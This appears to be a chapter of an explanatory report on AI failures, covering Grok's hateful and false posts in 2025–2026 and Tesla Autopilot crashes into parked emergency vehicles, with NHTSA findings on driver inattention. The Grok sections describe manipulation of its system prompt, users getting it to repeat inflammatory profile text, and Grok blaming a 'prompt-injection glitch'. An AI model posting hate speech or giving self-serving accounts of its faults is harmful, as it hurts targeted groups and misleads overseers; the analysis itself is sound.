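The program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The network's weights, the settings it acquired in training, normally stay fixed while people use the model, so one user's abusive messages do not change it for the next person. A company may, however, train a later version on saved conversations.

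A chatbot can also produce hateful replies because its training text contained a lot of hate speech. Developers train models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web, and some of that is racist. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), was trained partly on posts from X, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

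Developers then train the model to refuse hateful requests. People, or other models, compare possible answers to such a request, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely. This makes hateful text unlikely, but the model can still produce it, so an unusual request or instruction may bring it back.

Hateful replies can also come from the operator's standing instructions, called a system prompt. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that chatbot operators often add such a prompt to the user's message without showing it to the user. The prompt may set a tone or list things to refuse. According to State of Digital Publishing, Grok's prompt included an instruction to decline restricted requests politely and explain why. An operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the change affects every user at once.

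In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification", CBS News reported. The researcher Matthew Guzdial argued to 404 Media that somebody had put extra text in front of users' messages. He said a subtler change to the model's weights would have taken far longer and affected only relevant questions. Independent researchers later got similar answers by adding such text themselves, which supports his explanation.

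### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes an exchange in which Grok accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It then made an insinuation about a Jewish surname, and elaborated when users asked what it meant. The surname came from an X account that appears to have had no connection with the woman.

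xAI's apology gave a detailed cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had brought a set of old, discarded instructions back into use, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. They remained active for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay was online.

The company said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault disappears. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that xAI blamed. They instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer, and to reinforce hate speech that users had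 already posted in a thread.

An instruction to match the tone of a thread could plausibly lead Grok to post hate speech, because it makes a hateful reply more likely when the thread is already hateful. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next reply has even more hateful text to match. The result resembles the popular account of Tay, but the model has not learned anything, so the effect does not carry over to a new thread.

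Other explanations compete with xAI's or add to it. Over the July 4 weekend, the company had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. It removed that line on the Tuesday evening, according to The Decoder. Czopek concluded that the instructions, the model's training and the posts it gathers probably all contributed. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly begun using its next model, Grok 4. She said a real fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

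The timing supports xAI's version, since the worst posts appeared within the 16 hours, while the published line was in place before then. But the two sets of instructions encouraged similar behaviour, and both may have been active on July 8. xAI did not publish the results of its experiments, so nobody else could check them.

According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the apology also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true in the sense that nobody had changed the weights. But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic content had to come from the model's training data or from the X posts it was given, and its training to refuse was too weak to prevent it. To find out how much the model mattered, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to several companies'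 models and compare the replies.

xAI's first response was to delete posts and announce a block on hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). For a time Grok answered only with images. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish the prompt, along with tighter control over changes and constant monitoring. Less than two months later, faulty instructions ran for 16 hours. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders, but these instructions came in through a separate piece of code, so a reader of the published prompt might not have known about them. In another article, The Decoder called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed out that the company discloses little about Grok's training data or how it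 trains the model to behave.

### Recurrences and official action in 2026

The problem continued after the July repairs. In March 2026, users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes a Sky News analysis that found racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. A new inquest had ruled in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed.

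Some requests containing the word "vulgar" got no reply, possibly because xAI had blocked certain terms. Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told British MPs that some responses were unacceptable and that engineers were working to prevent a repeat (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*).

An episode in August 2026, ten years after Tay and on the same social network, was closer to Tay's first weakness. Users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles as its own words, including a false accusation that Musk had viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok's account attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means hiding commands in text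 that a model is supposed only to read. Copying a profile on request is a simpler fault, and an explanation generated by the chatbot itself can't replace an investigation.

Courts and regulators have acted, though mostly over matters other than hate speech. A Turkish court acted quickest, ordering a ban on Grok in July 2025 over insults to President Erdogan and others. French police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 in an investigation that covered Holocaust denial by Grok and sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

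Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated. A formal investigation is not a conviction, and no court has yet ruled on the Holocaust denial.

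Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. By October Ofcom was moving towards a decision and had found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

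Ofcom is dealing with hate speech on X separately. In May the company agreed to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, with a target of 85 percent within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. X met its targets in the first quarterly report, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it handles such content. The targets only cover how fast X reviews complaints, so they can't stop a chatbot from writing hate speech. The European Commission also has an open case on whether X fails to curb hate speech.

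### Hostile users and foreseeable users

Microsoft and xAI both attributed their chatbots' posts to users' actions. Microsoft described an attack on Tay. Musk said in July 2025 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and in March 2026 Grok generated a reply attributing its posts to users' explicit requests for vulgar insults, as MyJoyOnline reports. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over illegal images made with Grok, while facing lawsuits over such images itself (Masnick and Bode).

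This is partly true. Many of Tay's worst posts existed only because people dictated them, and someone who has a machine post Holocaust denial is responsible for it. Companies also can't anticipate every trick. Lee wrote that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse such a system without learning from mistakes.

Hostile users on Twitter were easy to predict in 2016. A year earlier, the website Gawker had tricked an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter into posting passages from *Mein Kampf*, exploiting much the same weakness as Tay's repetition of what users told it. Car-safety regulators expect manufacturers to plan for this kind of foreseeable misuse. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted and who had been a target of online harassment, blamed "content-neutral algorithms". Microsoft accepted part of the criticism when it took responsibility for failing to foresee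 the attack.

How much blame users deserve depends on what they asked for. They deserve the most blame when they dictated the words, as in many of Tay's posts and in the profile trick of 2026, although in both cases the company had built the function that published them. In March 2026, users asked for abuse, and Grok supplied the false claim about Hillsborough. In July 2025, some threads were already hateful, but xAI said its instructions made Grok amplify them. Users played no part in May 2025, when Grok raised South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

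## Why Teslas on Autopilot drove into parked emergency and road-works vehicles

Unlike most of Tay's and Grok's failures, the Tesla crashes did not depend on hostile users. Cars with forward-facing sensors drove into large vehicles that were stopped on the road ahead, often with lights flashing. Part of the reason is that, long before Autopilot, carmakers designed cruise control to ignore most stationary objects.

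### Cruise control, steering and emergency braking

Autopilot's traffic-aware cruise control holds the speed the driver has set if it detects no vehicle ahead in the lane. If it detects a slower vehicle ahead, called the lead vehicle, it adjusts the car's speed to stay a chosen number of seconds behind. A two-second gap is about 58 metres at 65 miles per hour and 19 metres at 21. Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane and works only while the cruise control is on.

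Two other functions are meant for emergencies. Forward collision warning shows a message and sounds an alarm when the car is about to hit something. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time, and is available whether or not Autopilot is on.

The Model S in the Culver City crash had a forward-facing camera, a radar and several ultrasonic sensors. The NTSB notes that the car's manual described the cruise control as a feature for comfort and convenience, "not a collision warning or avoidance system". Tesla relied on the emergency brakes and the driver to stop the car for a parked truck, but a driver who has spent months watching cruise control slow the car for traffic may reasonably expect it to stop for the truck too.

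### Why stationary vehicles are hard to detect

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and a shift in its frequency shows how fast the gap is closing. The software can then work out how fast the object itself is moving along the road:

speed of object = speed of car − closing speed.

If a car doing 65 miles per hour closes on a van at 5 miles per hour, the van is doing 60. An object it closes on at 65 is standing still. That object could be a fire engine, a bridge, a tree or a road sign, and radar of this kind is bad at distinguishing them because it measures direction only crudely. Suppose it cannot separate objects less than four degrees apart. At 100 metres, four degrees spans about 7 metres, or nearly two freeway lanes, so the radar could not distinguish a truck in the lane from a sign beside the road. Autonomous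 Vehicle Engineering (2021) likewise attributed the radar's difficulty in distinguishing objects to its narrow beam and limited resolution.

Engineers dealt with this problem about two decades before the Culver City crash, when the first cars with adaptive cruise control went on sale. *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) explains that they had the software ignore anything that was not moving. That rule is nearly always right on freeways. Raj Rajkumar, who studies autonomous driving at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that Tesla's radar still had the same weakness. In an article reproduced on dotat.at, he said such radars were apparently meant for moving objects and seemed "not very good" at detecting stationary ones.

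Reacting to every stationary echo would be dangerous too. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and parked cars in a year, and its software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an obstacle in the lane. The car would brake hard for no reason ten times a year, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

A camera can help, since a fire engine and a road sign look different. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree. Such a rule reduces false alarms but misses more real obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor reports a non-existent obstacle once in 100 occasions and detects a real one 90 times in 100. If their errors are independent, both give the same false alarm only once in 10,000 occasions. But both detect a real obstacle only 81 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9), so missed obstacles nearly double, from 10 in 100 to 19.

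The camera's software also has to recognise the objects in view, and according to Tesla, complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent this. A fire engine has an open rear deck, equipment compartments and lights at every corner. A crash attenuator truck, which shields road workers, carries a large folding cushion at the back to absorb a collision. At an accident scene such vehicles often stand at an angle, so an approaching camera faces a corner instead of the usual rear end. This looks like distribution shift, since ordinary traffic contains very few fire engines parked diagonally, but Tesla has not published what its training images contained.

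A car that ignores stationary objects can do much more harm than Google did by blocking a photo label altogether. Filtering out those objects made sense only while the driver was watching for the rare one that mattered.

### Culver City, second by second

According to the NTSB's report on the Culver City crash, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 miles per hour about five minutes before the impact, on a road with a limit of 65. Traffic was heavy, so the car was following other vehicles at a much lower speed.

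| Time before impact | Speed of the Tesla | What was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 seconds | Rose from 9 to 18 mph | A lead vehicle 9 to 14 metres away |
| 7 to 4 seconds | Steady at 21 mph | A second lead vehicle; the gap shrank from 45 to 33 metres |
| 4 to 3 seconds | About 21 mph | The lead vehicle moved to the right |
| 3 to 0 seconds | Rose from 21 to 31 mph | The fire truck; no lead vehicle |
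| 0.49 seconds | Still rising | The system detected a stationary object and warned the driver |
| Impact | 30.9 mph | The rear of the fire truck |

The second lead vehicle was slowing, and the shrinking gap implies that it averaged only about 12 miles per hour. A driver who watched it slow down and swerve might have guessed that something was in the way. But once the cruise control no longer detected a lead vehicle, it accelerated the car towards 80 miles per hour, as it would on an empty road. The emergency brakes never came on, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

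Engineers call this a cut-out scenario, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told Carrier Management that it was "one of the hardest scenarios". The sensors have only a few seconds to detect the obstacle. Tesla warned drivers about this situation in its manual, especially above 50 miles per hour. But the Culver City car never exceeded 31 miles per hour in the 15 seconds before the crash, so high speed can't explain the failure.

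The NTSB could not establish which part of the detection failed because it did not have the camera data. The software may have discarded the truck's radar echo, the camera may not have recognised the truck, or both may have happened.

The half-second warning was too late to avoid a collision. At 30.9 miles per hour a car covers 13.8 metres a second, so in 0.49 seconds it travels

13.8 × 0.49 ≈ 6.8 metres.

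Once the brakes are fully on, the distance a car needs to stop is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its rate of slowing. Hard braking on a dry road is about 0.8 g, or 7.8 metres per second squared, which gives

13.8² / (2 × 7.8) ≈ 12 metres.

Even if the emergency brakes had acted at full force at the moment of the warning, the car would have hit the truck at roughly 20 miles per hour. This estimate uses the car's final speed as its speed at the warning. The car was still accelerating and was probably doing about 29 miles per hour when the warning came, so it needed about 11 metres to stop and had 6.6.

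An attentive driver had much more room. If the car gained speed evenly over the last three seconds, its average speed was about 11.6 metres per second, and the truck was about 35 metres away when the acceleration began. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to notice the truck and press the brake, the car would have covered about 16 metres and reached 26 miles per hour before it began to slow. Braking at 0.8 g would have taken about another 9 metres, so the car would have stopped about 10 metres short of the truck.

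The driver would not have needed quick reflexes to stop in time. Under the same assumptions, he could have taken up to about 2.2 seconds to react. If the lead vehicle cleared the lane four seconds before the impact instead of three, he had about a second more. On a wet road, with half the braking force, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped with only about two metres to spare. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

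Accelerating from 21 to 31 miles per hour more than doubled the Tesla's kinetic energy. Hard braking from 21 miles per hour takes only about 5.6 metres, so if the car had held that speed and detected the truck from the same distance, prompt emergency braking could just about have stopped it in time. Making the cruise control wait a few seconds before speeding up after a lead vehicle leaves the lane would therefore have been useful, even with the same sensors. The delay would have annoyed some drivers, since other cars tend to move into a gap in heavy traffic.

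### An earlier crash at Handan

Two years before the Culver City crash, a very similar one killed a Tesla driver in China. On January 20, 2016, 23-year-old Gao Yaning was driving his father's Model S on a highway near Handan, in Hebei province, when it hit the back of a road-sweeping truck.

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 231* wrongly states that the Tesla "crashed into and killed a road sweeper", which suggests that the victim was a street cleaner. The police report cited by Fortune (2016) describes a road-sweeping vehicle, and the person who died was the Tesla's driver.

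Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot* describes dashboard camera footage of the crash. A car ahead moves from the left lane to the centre, leaving an orange sweeping truck directly in the Tesla's path, partly on the shoulder. The Tesla does not slow down, and no warning seems to sound. Local police found no evidence that anyone had braked. Tesla said the sweeper had been visible for nearly 20 seconds. That is compatible with the video if part of the truck was visible beyond the car in front, but it could also mean that the other car's lane change mattered less here than at Culver City.

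Many retellings overstate how certain it is that Autopilot was on. Tesla said in 2016 that it had "no way of knowing" because the damaged car could not send its data. The father's lawyer later told Jalopnik that data from a memory card in the car showed Autopilot was on.

In 2018 Chinese media reported that Tesla had accepted that Autopilot was on, according to CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver*. The source was a lawyer in the case, but Yicai Global noted that the original broadcast did not say which side the lawyer represented. A news report in the AI Incident Database says Tesla considered the investigation incomplete. Autopilot was probably on, since the car also held a steady speed and position in the lane, but the evidence is weaker than the vehicle data from Culver City.

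Police held Gao mainly responsible and named the sweeping trucks' inadequate safety equipment as a secondary cause. The father's lawsuit against Tesla was still open in 2018.

The two cars probably had the same generation of sensors. The Culver City car used Tesla's first Autopilot hardware, and Tesla didn't introduce the second generation until October 2016, nine months after Gao's death. If Autopilot was on at Handan, Tesla had two years to learn from that cut-out crash before the one in Culver City.

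### The sixteen crashes on NHTSA's list

The list of sixteen collisions that NHTSA compiled, with their fifteen injuries and one death, shows that Culver City was not a freak event.

| Year | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Culver City, California (January) |
| 2019 | Norwalk, Connecticut, and Cloverdale, Indiana (both December) |
| 2020 | West Bridgewater, Massachusetts (January); Cochise County, Arizona (July); Charlotte, North Carolina (August); Houston, Texas (November) |
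| 2021 | Mount Pleasant, South Carolina (January); Montgomery County, Texas (February); Lansing, Michigan (March); Belmont, California (April); Miami, Florida (May); San Diego, California (July); Orlando, Florida (August); Petaluma, California (September) |
| 2022 | Desert Center, California (January) |

The document places the 2020 collision with a police vehicle in El Paso in its text but in Houston in its list. When NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, it counted 17 injuries in the first eleven crashes. It later dropped one of these crashes, at Laguna Beach, because the struck vehicle had been parked out of traffic with no lights on. That may account for the lower number of injuries, but the agency does not explain the change.

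At Mount Pleasant, the Tesla hit a crash attenuator truck. NHTSA learned of the collision from Tesla's reply to a letter of April 2021. The crash shows that the problem extended beyond police cars and fire engines. Software that recognised every emergency vehicle would still have to deal with road-works trucks, broken-down cars and anything else stationary in a lane.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autosteer. Forward collision warnings came on just before impact in most of them, and the emergency brakes activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. The sensors therefore often detected the obstacle, but far too late. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres in a second and needs about 54 metres to stop when braking at 0.8 g, even with no delay.

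A person could have reacted much earlier. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour travels more than 230 metres in that time. On the same assumptions as before, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs under 100 metres to stop. Why the drivers did not use this time is a separate question about supervision.

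The sixteen cases establish that the same failure recurred for four years, in ten states, on the type of road where the system was supposed to work best. They can't show that Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles more often than human drivers do. Human drivers hit them as well, and NHTSA did not say how many such scenes Teslas passed safely.

### Other makers' cars

Other companies' systems have the same basic weakness. Volvo warns in its manual page *Radar sensor* that its adaptive cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles and is not a system for avoiding collisions. Tesla warned more mildly in its manual that the car "may not" brake for them.

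In 2018 Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, assessed the driver assistance of ten cars, including an Audi A6, a Nissan Leaf, a Toyota Corolla and a Tesla Model S, in tests that included cut-out scenarios. The NTSB, summarising the results, wrote that several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even without a cut-out, but did not name them.

Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, BlueCruise, has been involved in similar crashes. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it struck stationary vehicles on highways at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people, and the NTSB investigated both.

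Nobody has published a fair comparison of crash rates between makers. In 2021 NHTSA asked twelve other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems and the incidents reported to them, but its list of sixteen crashes comes from an investigation of Tesla alone. A maker with more cars on the road, or with drivers who use the system more, will have more crashes even if its technology is no worse. The detection problem is common to the industry, so whether Tesla handled it worse than its competitors depends largely on what each company did to keep drivers watching the road.

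### Emergency lights and the loss of the radar

After NHTSA opened its investigation, it sent Tesla a letter asking how its cars detected a crash scene, including flashing lights, road flares and the reflective vests of emergency workers. Transport Topics' *US Asks Tesla How Autopilot Responds to Emergency Vehicles* reports that the letter was dated August 31, 2021. Within six weeks, NHTSA wrote to Tesla again about software updates intended to improve detection of emergency lights in low light.

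Looking for flashing lights is sensible because they mark the scenes that the radar filter handled worst and can be visible from far away. But the fix was narrow, much like Google's blocked label. An update for low light would not have helped at Culver City, where the crash happened at 8:40 in the morning. It also would not help with a stalled car that has no lights on.

The Desert Center crash happened in January 2022, after NHTSA's letter about the updates. NHTSA does not say whether the car had the new software or whether it was dark, so the crash is not evidence that the updates failed. No test of how well they worked seems to be public.

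Tesla made a bigger change in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. This removed the old filter and the need for two sensors to agree. Software that recognises a truck by its appearance can in principle do so whether or not the truck is moving. But cameras need a clear view. According to Fortune (2024), nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors, which work better in the dark and in poor visibility. Critics told the magazine that Tesla's cars lacked the sensors they would need to drive themselves.

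### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also steers on city streets. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility after four reported cases. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine, with one death and one injury. It then moved the case to an engineering analysis, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

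The investigation concerns software that Tesla developed when it moved to cameras alone. It is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed similar crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

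The outcome resembles that of the Culver City crash, but the technical cause is different. The older cars used both cameras and radar, and could fail to brake when the two disagreed. Camera-only cars have no radar to detect an obstacle that the cameras miss, so when an image is poor, the software has to estimate how poor it is from the image itself.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said that its "direct photon-counting" method eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the software update or which cars had it.

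Judging the risk from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars requires knowing how far the cars drove with FSD on, particularly in fog or glare. NHTSA also suspects that the count is too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the agency from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

NHTSA has since requested much of the missing information in a letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a crash rate to be calculated, though not a separate one for fog. It also asked how often the detection software raised correct alarms, raised false ones and missed real problems. Another request covers a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Fewer alarms can be an improvement if most were false, because drivers learn to ignore a system that is often wrong. But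 a quieter alert is easier to miss, and nothing public shows how Tesla weighed that risk against the benefit of fewer alarms.

One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar was valuable, but the document is not public, and it would be unwise to infer much more from the title alone.

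Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to reply and faced fines of up to $27,874 a day if it did not answer fully. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither.

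## Why supervising drivers did not intervene, and who was held responsible

Drivers using Autopilot often had several seconds to see a parked fire engine and brake, and many did nothing. Some were careless. But psychologists had warned long before Autopilot that people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. Regulators and a jury later had to decide how to divide the blame between the drivers and Tesla, which had made them responsible for supervising the system.

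### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the control of industrial processes. She observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then rely on a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Research on watchkeeping had already found that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People who seldom do the job by hand also get worse at it, yet they have to take over at the hardest moments, when the machine can't handle the job.

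Drivers find it harder to stay alert as the system becomes more reliable. A system that failed every day would annoy them but keep them alert. Suppose instead that a car's cruise control misses an obstacle once in 10,000 miles. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month with it would encounter one such failure every ten months on average. Each of the hundreds of uneventful trips in between would make looking away seem a little safer.

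A field trial published in 2021 had a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars to volunteers for a month. Drivers whose cars could keep themselves in lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, though only ten people had such cars.

Drivers who are watching the road may also fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track until a stationary car or a garbage bag appeared in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still hit the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. The same expectation may explain some of the Tesla collisions with emergency vehicles in which the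 car detected hands on the wheel but the driver took no evasive action.

### Steering force as a proxy for attention

Autopilot in the Culver City car monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a set time, it displayed an instruction to put his hands on the wheel. The NTSB obtained from Tesla the following times for a divided highway in normal conditions.

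| Situation | Time without torque before the first message |
|---|---|
| Above 45 mph, no vehicle ahead | 2 minutes |
| Above 45 mph, following a vehicle | 3 minutes |
| Between 8 and 25 mph | 10 minutes |

If the driver still applied no torque, the car sounded a warning 15 seconds after the message and another 10 seconds later. After 5 more seconds it sounded a third and began to slow to a stop. A driver following traffic at 65 miles per hour could therefore cover nearly four miles before the car began to slow. Any torque cancelled the warnings and restarted the count.

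Tesla allowed the most time in slow traffic, perhaps because low-speed crashes are rarely severe. But the Culver City crash happened in slow traffic, behind a vehicle that hid the fire truck.

Autopilot was on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds of that driver's commute, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. He had probably touched it for longer, since a light touch may not produce enough torque to register. He told investigators that he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. Torque was a poor measure of attention because a driver could apply it without looking at the road, and the car could also fail to detect any from a driver who was watching.

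In the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, the car displayed its message four times, and the driver waited long enough to hear a sound only once. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but at that low speed it would not warn him until 10 minutes had passed. By 2019 Tesla had cut the limit for slow traffic to two minutes, so the newer software would probably have shown him a message before the crash. He might have looked up, or just nudged the wheel, as he had presumably done after the earlier messages.

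Tesla already knew of the weakness. In 2017 the NTSB had published its findings on a crash near Williston, Florida, between a Model S on Autopilot and a tractor-trailer. The agency called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement, because driving is a visual task and people can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing attention. By August 2019, all except Tesla had replied.

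In its statement of probable cause for the Culver City crash, the NTSB cited the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and a design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". The agency does not assign blame or liability, and federal law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

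NHTSA looked for a pattern across 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. It set aside 489 and sorted the other 467 into three groups, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The regulator's fuller account gives the numbers behind each decision.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal: the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
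| Low traction: the car lost its grip | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent override: the driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: trial version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The low-traction crashes happened on surfaces such as wet roads, where the tyres lost their grip and the car usually left its lane almost at once. The override crashes came from a confusing design. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds. Drivers had the wrong idea of what the car was doing, which engineers call mode confusion.

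All the deaths in the three groups were in the frontal group. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds, more than enough to stop from 65 miles per hour on a dry road. NHTSA argued that even with less than two seconds, prompt action could have made the crash less severe.

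In 135 incidents with usable records, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78 percent either did not steer or steered less than a second before it. In a fatal crash near Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

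These percentages cover only crashes, and drivers who looked up and braked in time rarely crashed. The sample would include many late reactions even if most people supervised Autopilot well, so it can't show how often drivers stop paying attention. But NHTSA also found that these drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement, so a driver could satisfy the car's checks and still miss a hazard in plain view.

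### How Autopilot compared with other systems

Any Level 2 system can make drivers complacent, so NHTSA also asked other carmakers about their systems and tested some of their cars. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on.

One difference was that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering by hand, and if they persisted, Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed on their own. Tesla's design discouraged the small corrections that keep a driver involved in driving. The Culver City driver told investigators that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel.

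NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver still has work to do.

NHTSA published no scores for individual makers, so outsiders can't check how far Tesla was from the rest. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, whereas most competitors wait for customers to make a claim, so Tesla would have more known crashes even if its cars were no worse. NHTSA thought this did not fully explain the difference. Besides the number of crashes, it gave weight to their circumstances, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

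The agency described the result as "foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that a manufacturer can predict from how people normally behave. For example, chair makers know that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under them is a bad chair even if its label warns against standing on it. By the same reasoning, the owner's manual, which the Culver City driver had never read, was not a sufficient defense for Tesla. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

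### The recall and the doubts about it

On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. In its filing, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

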